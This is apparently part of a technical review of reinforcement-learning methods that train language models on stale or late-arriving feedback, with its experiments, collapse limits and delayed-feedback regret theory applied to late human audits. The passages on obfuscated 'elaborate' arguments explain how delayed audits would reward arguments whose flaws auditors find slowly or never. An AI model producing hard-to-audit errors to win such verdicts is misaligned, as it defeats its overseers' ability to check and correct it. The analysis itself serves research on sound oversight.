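Language models tolerate staler data than we would expect from the way importance weights explode over long responses. In the most favourable tests, models trained only on data at least 256 updates old became about as good at mathematics as models trained on fresh data. In the least favourable, at the same learning rate, training collapsed after 32 updates on data that was at most 7 updates old. The outcome depends on how far each update moves the policy and how the algorithm handles the few tokens whose probabilities have changed most, but these two factors don't fully explain why the results differ.

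### Using every response 256 updates late

Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles late feedback. The current model answers a batch of mathematics problems, and the program stores the answers. After k further updates, it trains the model on them once and discards them. Each batch has 256 problems with eight answers each and is used over four updates, so the data is 256 to 259 updates old when k = 256, and even "fresh" data, with k = 0, is up to 3 updates old. During the first k updates, the model trains on the original base model's answers because no newer ones have left storage yet. A full run takes 4,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

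With the usual clipping, GRPO performed worse as the staleness of its training data, k, rose from 0 to 32, 64, 128 and 256. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned more slowly and levelled off lower. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 49.3% with fresh data (k = 0) and 45.7% at k = 256.

They then removed the clipping. At k = 256, the unclipped run at first did much better than the clipped one, and at times matched training on fresh data, but it later collapsed. Removing the clipping should not have helped if the old answers had lost their value, so those answers evidently still contained most of what the model needed to learn, and clipping had been discarding some of it.

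Clipping removed only 1.22% of tokens when Qwen2.5-32B trained at k = 256 (compared with 0.05% with fresh data), so it is surprising that it did so much harm. The harm seems to come from which tokens it removed. Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million tokens from the middle of a run on the 7B model. The further a token's importance ratio was from 1, the higher the *entropy* tended to be, meaning that the model was less certain what to write at that point. Commonly clipped tokens included "Thus", "verify", "simplify" and "determine", which often begin a new step of reasoning. In an audited debate, the decision to check a lemma or merely assert it probably starts with a token of this kind, so clipping may discard a late verdict where it would be most useful.

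### Limiting the average change

Their remedy, Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization (M2PO), limits how much the probabilities have changed on average over a batch, not for each token separately. With rᵢ for the importance ratio of token i, it computes

$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2$$

The average covers only the tokens that PPO could clip, meaning those whose probability has already moved the way the reward pushes it. If the average is above 0.04, the algorithm drops the token with the largest value and recomputes the average, repeating this until the average is 0.04 or lower. The remaining tokens enter the update with their full ratios.

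An average squared log-ratio of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2, or a change in probability of roughly 20%. PPO's usual range is about as wide, but M2PO allows a few tokens to go far outside it if the others have changed little. Suppose 990 tokens have a log-ratio of 0.1 and ten have become eight times more likely. The average square is then 0.053, and M2PO has to drop four of the ten to bring it below 0.04, while PPO would drop all ten.

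Squaring prevents increases and decreases from cancelling, which can make the more common measure, the average log-ratio, look small when many tokens have changed a lot. Zheng and colleagues also prove that if every ratio lies between 1/R and R, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)^2\big]\le R^2M_2$$

The left side is the amount by which the average squared token weight exceeds 1. At M₂ = 0.04, the bound is 0.09 if no ratio exceeds 1.5, but 2.56 if the largest is 8. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the mask also removes extreme ratios.

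They tested six models. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, k = 256 | M2PO, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

The delay lowered plain GRPO's scores by 2.6 to 10.6 points, and M2PO made up for nearly all of this loss or more. The table compares different algorithms and has no column for M2PO with fresh data, so it isn't evidence that old data is better than fresh data. M2PO's mask may well help with fresh data too. On Qwen3-1.7B, M2PO removed 0.02% of tokens at k = 256, while plain GRPO clipped 0.07% even with fresh data.

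Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight benchmarks. Choosing checkpoints this way raises all the scores a little and would hide a collapse late in a run, so the training curves are better evidence of stability than the table. On Qwen2.5-32B, M2PO's reward was lower than the fresh run's at first because its first 256 updates used base-model answers, but it then caught up and stayed level.

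Other algorithms did worse at k = 256. GSPO remained stable but lost about as much accuracy as GRPO. AReaL and three methods that loosen or replace the clipping rule mostly broke down early on Llama-3.2-3B. AReaL's recent anchor keeps clipping from discarding old data at the start, but this is evidently not enough when all the data is old. On programming problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with M2PO at k = 256 did about as well as one trained with GRPO on fresh data.

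M2PO could also keep some late verdicts that PPO discards. If an action's probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, PPO ignores a bad verdict on it. The action's squared log-ratio is 1.92, but in a batch with 99 tokens whose probabilities haven't changed, the average is 0.019, which is low enough for M2PO to keep the verdict. In a batch full of tokens whose probabilities had fallen this much, M2PO would drop most of them. Like PPO, M2PO doesn't limit the weight of a bad verdict on an action that has become more likely.

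These results are consistent with the calculation that whole-response weights become useless on long texts. By the same formula, a spread of 0.2 in the log-ratios would give a 1,000-token response an average squared weight of e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. M2PO avoids such weights by correcting each token separately, and the resulting bias did little harm, at least on these tasks.

### Training on data frozen for 1,024 updates

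Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, wanted to make training faster. Switching between generating answers and training on them takes time and memory, so they split a run of 4,096 updates into only four stages. In each stage, the current model answers about 33,000 problems eight times each, then trains on those answers for 1,024 updates. The answers are fresh at the start of the stage and 1,023 updates old by the end. Their average age is about 512 updates, compared with about 257 in Zheng and colleagues' test, but every stage includes some fresh data.

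The same dilemma appeared with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed more and more tokens during a stage, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, training progressed strongly at first and then collapsed.

In runs that collapsed, the average importance ratio of tokens in badly scored answers fell sharply beforehand, while in stable runs it stayed near 1. Training in the collapsed runs kept lowering the probability of these old answers long after the model had stopped writing anything like them.

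To find out which updates did the damage, they marked as a *trigger* any token in a badly scored answer whose probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its old value. They then compared runs that left different tokens out of the update:

| Left out of badly scored answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Trigger tokens only | Collapse |
| Everything after the first trigger, except other triggers | Stable |
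| Everything after the first trigger | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

The harm came from ordinary-looking tokens that followed the triggers in the same answer. The triggers themselves hardly affected the weights, because the ratio multiplies the gradient and their ratios were tiny.

Suppose the old policy opened an argument with a certain phrase 10% of the time, and the current policy does so 0.0005% of the time. The ratio at the phrase is 0.00005, so the phrase is a trigger. The next 500 tokens follow naturally from the phrase under both policies, so each has a ratio near 1, and token-level GRPO penalises all 500 at full strength. A correction that accounted for how rarely the current policy reaches those tokens would multiply each penalty by 0.00005. Penalising text that the model almost never writes can still do harm, presumably because the same weights also determine what the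 model does in situations that still come up.

Tian and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let m be the share of the training tokens that follow such a break, and suppose the current policy reaches them at most r times as often as the old one did. A standard measure of the mismatch between the two policies, the chi-square divergence, is then at least

$$\frac{m(1-r)^2}{r}$$

With m = 1% and r = 0.0001, this is about 100, even if all those tokens have a ratio of exactly 1. The theorem shows that the mismatch can be huge where token ratios look normal. It doesn't prove that the mismatch causes collapse. The evidence for that is the comparison of masks.

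Their method, μ-GRPO, uses the wide clipping range of 0 to 5 and leaves out any badly scored answer that contains a trigger. Leaving out these answers removed an average of 0.17% to 4.03% of tokens, depending on the model. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks and the number of updates between data refreshes.

| Model | GRPO, 4 | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
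|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and fell 2.1 points short on Qwen3-8B. On that model, the share of tokens removed rose again in the last two stages, to 4.7%, so the mismatch may not have been under control. The table is also a useful check on M2PO by another group, and M2PO held up fairly well. It lost at most 1.4 points to standard GRPO and was better than μ-GRPO on Qwen3-8B.

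Tian and colleagues also tested μ-GRPO with a refresh every four updates, a comparison that is missing for M2PO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 47.7%, compared with 48.0% with a refresh every 1,024 updates, so the extra staleness did not measurably lower this model's score. A version that generated answers and trained at the same time, with a maximum lag of 1,024 updates, also scored 47.7%. In a programming test, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% and standard GRPO 39.3%, but μ-GRPO took less than half the time.

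Even here, accuracy fell when the data became too stale. With 4,096 updates in every run, accuracy was 47.3% for stages of 512 updates, 48.0% for 1,024, 46.1% for 2,048 and 45.7% for a single stage of 4,096. The single-stage run trained only on answers from the original model, yet it still beat plain GRPO with four refreshes, which scored 41.8%. In another test, where all runs made one pass through a fixed set of answers from the original model, making more updates improved accuracy despite the added staleness. Small batches (1,259 updates) led to 44.2% accuracy, and large batches (157 updates) led to 41.9%.

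Accuracy also depended on the settings. It fell to 43.6% without an upper limit on the ratio. With a looser definition of a trigger, at a tenth of the old probability, it was 45.2%, probably because the looser definition removed useful answers.

When audits arrive late, this remedy can cancel the auditor's bad verdicts. It removes only badly scored answers, but a single trigger anywhere in such an answer is enough to remove all of it, and a long argument that version 900 would phrase differently may well contain one. A developer could instead leave out only the text after the first trigger, which worked almost as well (47.6%). This keeps the verdict on step 212 if the step comes before the trigger. If the step comes after it, the verdict is lost, but version 900 hardly ever reaches that context, and penalising the step there is the kind of update that caused the collapses.

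### Staleness and learning rate together

Zheng's and Tian's groups both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the *synchronization interval*, which is how many updates pass before the answering model receives the latest weights. With an interval of 16, the data is 0 to 15 updates old. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using standard GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. A run counted as collapsed when its training reward dropped suddenly and severely. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

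| Learning rate | Interval 8 | Interval 16 | Interval 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the interval multiplied by the learning rate. All runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and all runs with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore halves the largest safe learning rate. Further runs at an interval of 32 narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

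The time of the collapse, by contrast, depends only on the learning rate. The number of updates times the learning rate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every failed Llama run. Qwen3-8B, tested only at an interval of 16, failed at twice that value. The Llama results match exactly partly because of rounding. Each collapse was dated by the version that wrote the bad answers, so at an interval of 32 only multiples of 32 are possible. Most settings were run only once, although three runs of the 3B model at an interval of 32 agreed with each other.

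Training can remain stable beyond this total. At an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3B model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, reaching 3.5 times the total at which unstable runs failed. A lower learning rate can therefore either make training stable or only postpone the failure. Early results don't show which, because unstable runs could improve on both training and test problems before they failed. Song and colleagues also tracked how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, but near the boundary this measure rose only shortly before the collapse, so it gave little warning.

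They explain the pattern as a feedback loop. Stale data adds an error to each update, and if that error points the way the weights have recently moved, it reinforces the movement. The optimizer evens out the size of its steps, so the weights drift at a roughly constant speed for a given learning rate. Training fails when the weights leave the region where the data is still useful. The distance to the edge of that region is fixed, so training fails at a roughly fixed cumulative learning rate.

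Their mathematics bounds the size of the error but not its direction, so the feedback is an assumption. In a simplified calculation, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reinforces movement on questions the model gets right less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones. Hard questions may therefore make stale training less stable, though their experiments didn't test this directly.

A developer could use the first regularity to convert a known safe setting to a longer delay. At an interval of 16, the Llama models were stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ and collapsed at 2 × 10⁻⁷. An interval of 200 is 12.5 times as long, so

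$$\eta_{200}=10^{-7}\times\frac{16}{200}=8\times10^{-9}$$

The setting that collapsed converts to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, so the largest safe learning rate should be between the two. This is an extrapolation, because none of the runs had an interval above 32.

By the same conversion, if updates keep pointing in similar directions, it would take 12,500 updates at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁹ to move the weights as far as 1,000 updates at 10⁻⁷. Each interval therefore allows about the same amount of movement, however many updates it contains. Lowering the learning rate to cope with a long delay makes training more stable but slower, and progress depends on how often fresh data arrives.

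### Why similar runs ended so differently

Song and colleagues' boundary does not fit the other experiments. At a delay of 256 updates and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the product of the two is 2.56 × 10⁻⁴, which is 80 times the level at which their Llama runs collapsed. Yet clipped GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B ran for 4,000 updates at these settings with a lower reward but no collapse. Tian and colleagues used four times that delay, and clipped GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B again levelled off instead of collapsing.

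Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide an even closer comparison in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with 4, 8 or 16 updates per batch of answers. They report that accuracy fell as the number of updates per batch rose, but they don't describe this as a collapse. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of problems, with the same learning rate and an interval of 16, and saw a collapse after 64 updates.

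Differences in the starting model, batch size, penalties for leaving the original policy, or software could matter. Song and colleagues recommend measuring the boundary again for each model and set-up. The inverse relation between delay and learning rate may well hold across set-ups, but the constant evidently varies.

Li and colleagues' result also qualifies the encouraging finding about 256 updates. The decline between 4 and 16 updates per batch appeared with GRPO, GSPO and DAPO (the 2025 language-model method, not the delay-adapted one), both with and without their own correction. Any delay, however short, may do some harm, though some algorithms lose less than others.

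The proposed correction, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), tries to identify old tokens that could just as well have come from the current policy. At each position, it finds M, the largest importance ratio among the likely tokens. It accepts the actual token, whose ratio is r, with probability r/M. An accepted token gets a weight of 1, while a rejected token keeps r as its weight. SIS accepted 80% to 95% of tokens even at 16 updates per batch, and it improved average accuracy for all three algorithms at every level of staleness tested.

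SIS is biased, although its paper describes it as unbiased. The accepted tokens follow the current policy, but removing them leaves rejected tokens that are no longer a fair sample from the old policy, so the ratio r doesn't correct them properly. For example, suppose the old policy chose between two tokens with equal probability and the current one chooses the first 80% of the time. The total weights should be 0.8 and 0.2, but SIS gives them 0.5 and 0.275. Their proportions are then 65% to 35%, between those of the old and current policies. Like a cap on the weights, SIS adds some bias but reduces noise, which may be why it helps.

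Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a software problem can be mistaken for staleness. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can compute different probabilities from the same weights. The gap can be large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because the two programs may choose different parts. On a 30-billion-parameter model of this type, DAPO collapsed, with entropy falling to almost zero and gradients growing about a hundredfold. Both SIS and a method that makes the two programs choose the same parts reduced the instability, and using both worked best. A test of how much delay a model tolerates therefore needs to start by comparing the two programs' probabilities at zero delay.

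Falling entropy is a problem in itself because the model stops trying alternatives. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the fall to fixed clipping limits. Making a rare but successful action more common would raise entropy, but with an upper limit of 1.2, PPO stops raising the probability of an action that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. BAPO adjusts the limits for each batch to balance the contributions of good and bad results. Fixed limits are likely to reduce the effect of late positive feedback on an unusual action.

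### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with a known final answer, plus some programming and question answering with search. A program marks each answer immediately and is almost always right. None of the experiments waited for a person's verdict, which would also be wrong more often than the program's. Instead, the experimenters imposed the delay or it came from reusing data.

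The mix of verdicts would also differ. Good and bad results balance within each GRPO group, but auditors may choose debates that already look suspicious, in which case most late verdicts will be bad. μ-GRPO's rule against badly scored answers did little harm when it removed a few percent of a balanced batch, but it could remove much of what the auditors found.

In the harshest tests, all the data was stale, so no recent data could correct the policy once it went wrong. A developer who also trains on immediate rewards has an easier task in that respect, but those rewards keep changing the policy during the audit, possibly in ways unrelated to the audited behaviour. None of these experiments measured how a policy trained on fresh rewards responds to a small number of very old ones.

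The delays were also short in calendar time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that an update can take as little as 60 seconds. At that speed, 256 updates take a little over four hours, 1,024 take 17 hours, and the single stage of 4,096 takes just under three days. Six weeks of uninterrupted training would include about 60,000 updates, nearly 15 times the longest delay in these tests.

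## What theory guarantees when feedback is delayed

Mathematical guarantees can cover delays of any length, even far longer than those in the experiments, but only for learners much simpler than a language model. A fixed delay slows these learners but doesn't prevent them from learning. The guarantees can fail when feedback on bad actions takes longer to arrive than feedback on good ones. This is a serious problem for late audits because well-hidden errors take longer to find.

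### Regret, and what delay adds to it

Theorists measure the cost of learning by *regret*, which is the total reward of the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the reward the learner actually earned. Over T rounds,

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t)$$

where r_t(a) is the reward that action a would have earned in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took. A learner that always picks an action 0.1 worse than the best has a regret of 0.1 × T. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, often like √T. That is 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

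The simplest case is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which the learner picks one of A actions each round and sees only that action's reward. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay increases regret by an additive term in *stochastic* problems, where each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and by a multiplicative factor in *adversarial* problems, where rewards may change arbitrarily from round to round.

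Their method for adversarial problems runs several copies of an ordinary learner in turn. If every reward arrives three rounds late, the program needs four copies. The first copy acts in round 1 and again in round 5, by which time it has its first reward. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each learns from only a quarter of the rounds. With a delay of d rounds, there are d + 1 copies, each with a regret of about √(T/(d + 1)), so the total is

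$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{d+1}}=\sqrt{(d+1)\,T}$$

A delay of 10,000 rounds therefore multiplies regret by about 100.

In a stochastic problem, one learner is enough, because any stored reward for an action is as informative as any other. When the learner chooses an action with no stored reward, the program repeats that action until one arrives. The number of outstanding rewards limits the extra regret, which does not grow with the number of rounds, T, if the delays are bounded. Joulani and colleagues had no lower bounds for bandits, so they couldn't prove that the contrast with adversarial problems was unavoidable. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) describes the contrast a little differently. In its analysis, delay adds a term to the regret in both kinds of problem, but that term grows with T only in adversarial problems.

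How a learner explores also affects how much it loses to delay. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, showed that when feedback takes d rounds to arrive, a standard learner that always takes the most promising action can incur the delay once per action, since it may need d rounds to find out that each action it favours is worse than expected. A learner that rotates through all the actions it hasn't ruled out incurs the delay only about once. In a simulation with 20 actions, rotating became the better strategy at a delay of around 200 rounds.

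### A million episodes with late feedback

In *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020) extended this theory to episodes with many steps. The learner plays K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. It incurs losses rather than earning rewards, and the losses can change arbitrarily between episodes. The feedback delay, counted in episodes, can vary from episode to episode, and D is the sum of the delays. The learner updates its policy whenever feedback arrives, and its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy.

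Suppose there are K = 1 million episodes and each verdict arrives 10,000 episodes late, so the total delay D is 10¹⁰. The best guarantees grow like √(K + D). Ignoring constants and other factors, the regret bound rises from 1,000 without delay to about 100,000, or from 0.001 to 0.1 per episode. If a failed episode has a loss of 1 and a successful one has a loss of 0, a regret of 0.1 per episode means ten more failures per hundred episodes than the best fixed policy. The average bound falls as training continues, but it takes 10 billion episodes to return to 0.001, because a fixed delay of d multiplies the number of episodes needed by d + 1.

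An auditor reports only on what the model did, which theorists call *bandit feedback*. The 2020 paper reached √(K + D) only under *full information*, where the learner sees the loss for every action in every state. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) was the first to reach it with bandit feedback. Its practical algorithm must solve a large optimization problem over all states at once in every episode. In 2023, Lancewicki and colleagues obtained a similar guarantee for policy optimization, which adjusts the action probabilities in each state separately and is the basis of PPO.

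The table compares the bounds for bandit feedback. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the delay term.

| Result | Growth with K and D | Regret in the example | Factor on the delay term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2020 | (K + D)^(2/3) | 4.6 million | H² |
| Jin and colleagues, 2022 | √(K + D) | 100,000 | H(HSA)^(1/4) |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, 2023 | √(K + D) | 100,000 | H³ |
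| Lower bound, 2020 | √(K + D) | 100,000 | H |

The 2020 bound guarantees nothing in this example, because a learner that fails every time has a regret of at most a million.

No algorithm can improve on √(K + D) in general. To see why, suppose the million episodes are divided into 100 blocks of 10,000, and each episode consists of a single choice between two actions. At the start of each block, a fair coin decides which action has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0 throughout the block. Feedback on a block starts to arrive only when the block is over, so the learner can do no better than guess, and its total loss is equivalent to 50 full blocks on average. The action with the lower total loss has a loss of 1 in only about 46 blocks. The learner's regret is therefore about four blocks, or 40,000 episodes. Without delay, it would have identified the better action after one episode of each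 block.

That argument holds only if costs keep changing. If costs come from a fixed distribution, the 2020 paper proves that delay adds only a term proportional to the longest delay. In the example, regret is then about 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000, and the 10,000 due to delay does not grow with further training. Audits fit this easier case if the questions and the auditor's standards stay the same, but less well if the debater's opponent is also in training, because the same argument may then win one month and lose the next.

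### Why the policy's movement sets the cost

The proofs compare the real learner with an imaginary one that receives every verdict immediately and even sees one episode ahead. With a learning rate of η, the imaginary learner's regret is at most about log A/η, because a slow learner takes longer to settle on good actions. The real learner also pays for the distance between the two policies. Each outstanding verdict could have moved the policy by at most about η, so an episode with 10,000 verdicts outstanding costs an extra 10,000η. Summed over all episodes, the outstanding verdicts number about K + D, and

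$$R\lesssim\frac{\log A}{\eta}+\eta\,(K+D)$$

As the learning rate η rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the best η is about 1/√(K + D), which makes both terms about √(K + D). With bandit feedback, the cost estimates are much noisier, and the 2023 proof uses the delay-adapted ratio to limit that noise.

In the example, this formula divides the learning rate by 100 for a delay of 10,000 episodes. Song and colleagues had to make a much steeper reduction, in direct proportion to the delay, to keep their language models from collapsing. The learner in the theorem stores separate probabilities for each state, so, unlike in a neural network, an update in one state can't damage its behaviour in others.

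*Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, a preprint by Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), uses the same idea to justify delaying feedback on purpose. The learner evaluates each policy using episodes played after it, while continuing to update. It keeps each later episode with a probability that depends on how likely the old policy was to take the same actions. The kept episodes are as informative as new ones from the old policy if the policy has changed only a little.

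This delay adds no more regret, in order of magnitude, than the estimation errors that the learner would have had anyway. The regret bound is the first to match the lower bound in its dependence on S, A, K and D together, although it still has extra factors of H. The method does not work for states that the policy rarely visits, because the policy changes too much before enough visits accumulate. The learner leaves out the estimates for those states and adds a bonus for exploring them instead. This is a limitation for audits, since a serious error may occur in a rare situation.

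### What the guarantees assume

Several assumptions behind these guarantees are doubtful for late audits.

**The set of situations is small, or simple in structure.** The bounds in the table require a finite number of states and grow with that number. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, so these bounds are useless for language. The factors of H also weaken the bounds. With 500 steps per episode, the delay term in the 2023 bound is 500³ × 100,000, or about 10¹³, while the largest possible regret is 500 per episode, or 500 million in all.

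Kulkarni and colleagues also cover an infinite number of states if costs and transitions are linear in a known list of features. The delay again adds a term that grows like √D. The 2023 paper's guarantee for a related linear case grew like D^(3/4), about 32 million in the example, and the learner needed a simulator of its environment. Language models don't meet the known-features condition, because they learn their own features and these change during training.

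*Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) allows more flexible prediction models, but each episode is a single choice. Its delay term is √(d_max × D), where d_max is the longest delay. This term is 10 million in the example, so the bound is again too large to guarantee anything. The proof also requires feedback to arrive in the order of the actions, but audits of simple cases usually finish first.

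**Verdicts arrive, and the delay does not keep growing.** A few missing verdicts do little harm. If one verdict in the example never arrives, it adds at most a million to a total delay of 10 billion, and the learner can skip it. The method with several copies is less robust because its performance depends on the longest delay. In a simulated grid world with 500 episodes and an average delay of 10, the longest delay was about 60, so each of about 60 copies learned from only eight episodes. A single learner that used whatever feedback was available did much better.

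A growing backlog is more serious. If auditors finish one case for every two episodes the model plays, episode k waits about k episodes for its verdict. The total delay is then about K²/2, and its square root is about 0.71K, so the bound on regret stays at about 0.71 per episode however long training lasts. Auditors can avoid this by checking a random sample small enough to keep up with. In stochastic bandits, if the learner sees a random share p of the results, the regret bound from Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues grows in proportion to 1/p. Auditing one case in ten therefore multiplies the bound by about ten, but it doesn't prevent learning.

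**The guarantees assume that mistakes during the wait are tolerable.** Regret adds up losses, so a thousand small ones count the same as one large one with the same total. No algorithm can learn from verdicts that haven't arrived. If the delay is 10,000 episodes, an agent that approves a fraudulent payment in 1% of episodes will approve about 100 before the first report arrives. Some guarantees even require bad actions. To learn an unknown environment without multiplying the delay's contribution to regret by the number of actions, the 2020 algorithm acts at random in each state until it has feedback on more than 2 × d_max visits, where d_max is the maximum delay. With a maximum delay of 10,000 episodes, a payment agent would have to approve or reject payments at random more than 20,000 times in every type of situation.

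**The results for episodes assume that delays do not depend on what the learner does.** An adversary fixes all costs and delays before training begins. Hard questions may take longer to audit than easy ones, and costly episodes may have longer delays. But the delay can't depend on which answer the model gives or how well it hides an error, although it almost certainly does with obfuscated arguments.

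### When hidden errors take longer to find

Suppose a model can argue in a plain or an elaborate style. Plain arguments are sound 80% of the time, and auditors settle every case within a month. Elaborate arguments are sound 60% of the time. Within a month, auditors approve these sound arguments and reject 4% of all elaborate arguments, but the remaining 36% contain flaws that take a year to find. After a month, the auditors have therefore approved 60 of every 64 elaborate arguments they have settled, or 94%, compared with 80% of plain arguments. Training on these verdicts would favour the elaborate style for most of a year, even though its arguments are less often sound.

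Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues studied delayed feedback in stochastic bandits. If delays are independent of rewards, a learner needs only some of the results. When half of them arrive within d rounds, the delay adds regret (reward lost compared with always choosing the best action) of order d, even if the other half never arrive. If delays depend on rewards, the missing results may differ from those the learner has seen, so the number missing matters much more.

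They proposed an algorithm that calculates two averages for each action, one counting every missing result as a success and the other counting every missing result as a failure. It discards an action only when that action's higher average is clearly below another action's lower average. In the example, the elaborate style's averages after a month are 60% and 96%, while the plain style is at 80%. The algorithm keeps both styles until enough of the missing results have arrived to bring the elaborate style's higher average clearly below 80%. This avoids discarding the better style by mistake, but the algorithm continues to use the worse one while it waits.

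Smaller differences between actions require a longer wait, so delayed feedback makes small flaws especially hard to correct. The guarantee requires the share of results still missing to be no more than a quarter of the gap between two actions. This means 95% of results must have arrived for a gap of 20 points, and 99.75% for a gap of one point. In some constructed problems, no algorithm can avoid losses from the time that 60% of results take to arrive for a 20-point gap, or 98% for a one-point gap.

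In a simulation of 60,000 rounds, the best of three actions had its successes reported 5,000 rounds late, and the other two had their failures reported equally late. A standard learner favoured the wrong actions early on and never made up the loss. Another permanently discarded the best action, so later reports of its successes could not help. The paper's algorithm did better than both.

Some errors may never be discovered. In *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, Han (2026) considers a verification service that confirms correct and incorrect predictions at different speeds and leaves some unreported. One theorem gives conditions under which learning is impossible. Suppose that for each of two actions, 60% of results are reported as good, 30% are reported as bad, and 10% never arrive. If the missing results are all good for one action and all bad for the other,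 the actions' true success rates differ by ten percentage points. No amount of data shows which action is better, so any learner can lose an average of at least five points per round, however long it runs.

Learning is possible if the missing share is smaller than the gap, but it becomes much slower as the two get close. If c is the missing share divided by the gap, the number of observations needed grows like 1/(1 − c)². When the missing share is 90% of the gap, learning takes about 100 times as many observations as when nothing is missing. Han proves that some increase of this kind is unavoidable.

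Han also shows that only the unreported failures of the worse actions weaken the guarantee, because the algorithm counts every missing result as a success. An audit programme could therefore leave many good results unreported as long as it reported nearly all the bad ones. Obfuscated arguments produce these unreported failures. If auditors never found the hidden flaws in the elaborate arguments, the algorithm would value that style at 96% indefinitely and favour it over the plain one.

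The regret caused by delay can also grow with the number of features that describe each action. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) studies the case where delays depend on the loss. With n features and an average delay of d rounds, some problems force a regret of about √n × d, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 features, this is 100 times the average delay.

In *Delay as Payoff in MAB* (2024), the delay is itself the reward, as it would be if a developer rewarded an agent for how long its work lasted before someone found a fault. Suppose one action always lasts D rounds and another always lasts D/2. No learner can tell them apart until D/2 rounds have passed, so the regret is at least proportional to D. In audits, such a reward would also favour errors that are hard to find.

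### When silence is ambiguous or a report names no episode

The algorithms above rely on a record of which results are still missing. Many real systems report only failures, so the absence of a report can mean either that an action was fine or that nobody has noticed the problem yet. If two payments in 100 lead to a complaint in the first month, the fraud rate could be 2% if all the fraud has been reported, or 20% if only one fraud in ten has been reported so far.

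*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, 2020) studies such partly observed feedback when each action has its own pattern of delay. In the long run, delay often increases regret by no more than a constant factor, even when some delays are extremely long. But the learner must know in advance a limit on how slowly reports can arrive, which is hard to know for errors that nobody has found yet.

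Feedback may also arrive without a record of the action that caused it. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) consider a learner that observes only the sum of all rewards arriving in a round. Delay still adds to regret instead of multiplying it, provided that the learner is given the average delay or a bound on it.

Han's reports identify the action but not the round in which the learner took it. One of the algorithms therefore repeats a single action for a whole block of rounds and counts only the reports that arrive in the second half of the block, when fewer of them concern earlier blocks. Each block for an action is twice as long as that action's previous block, so the blocks are eventually much longer than the delay.

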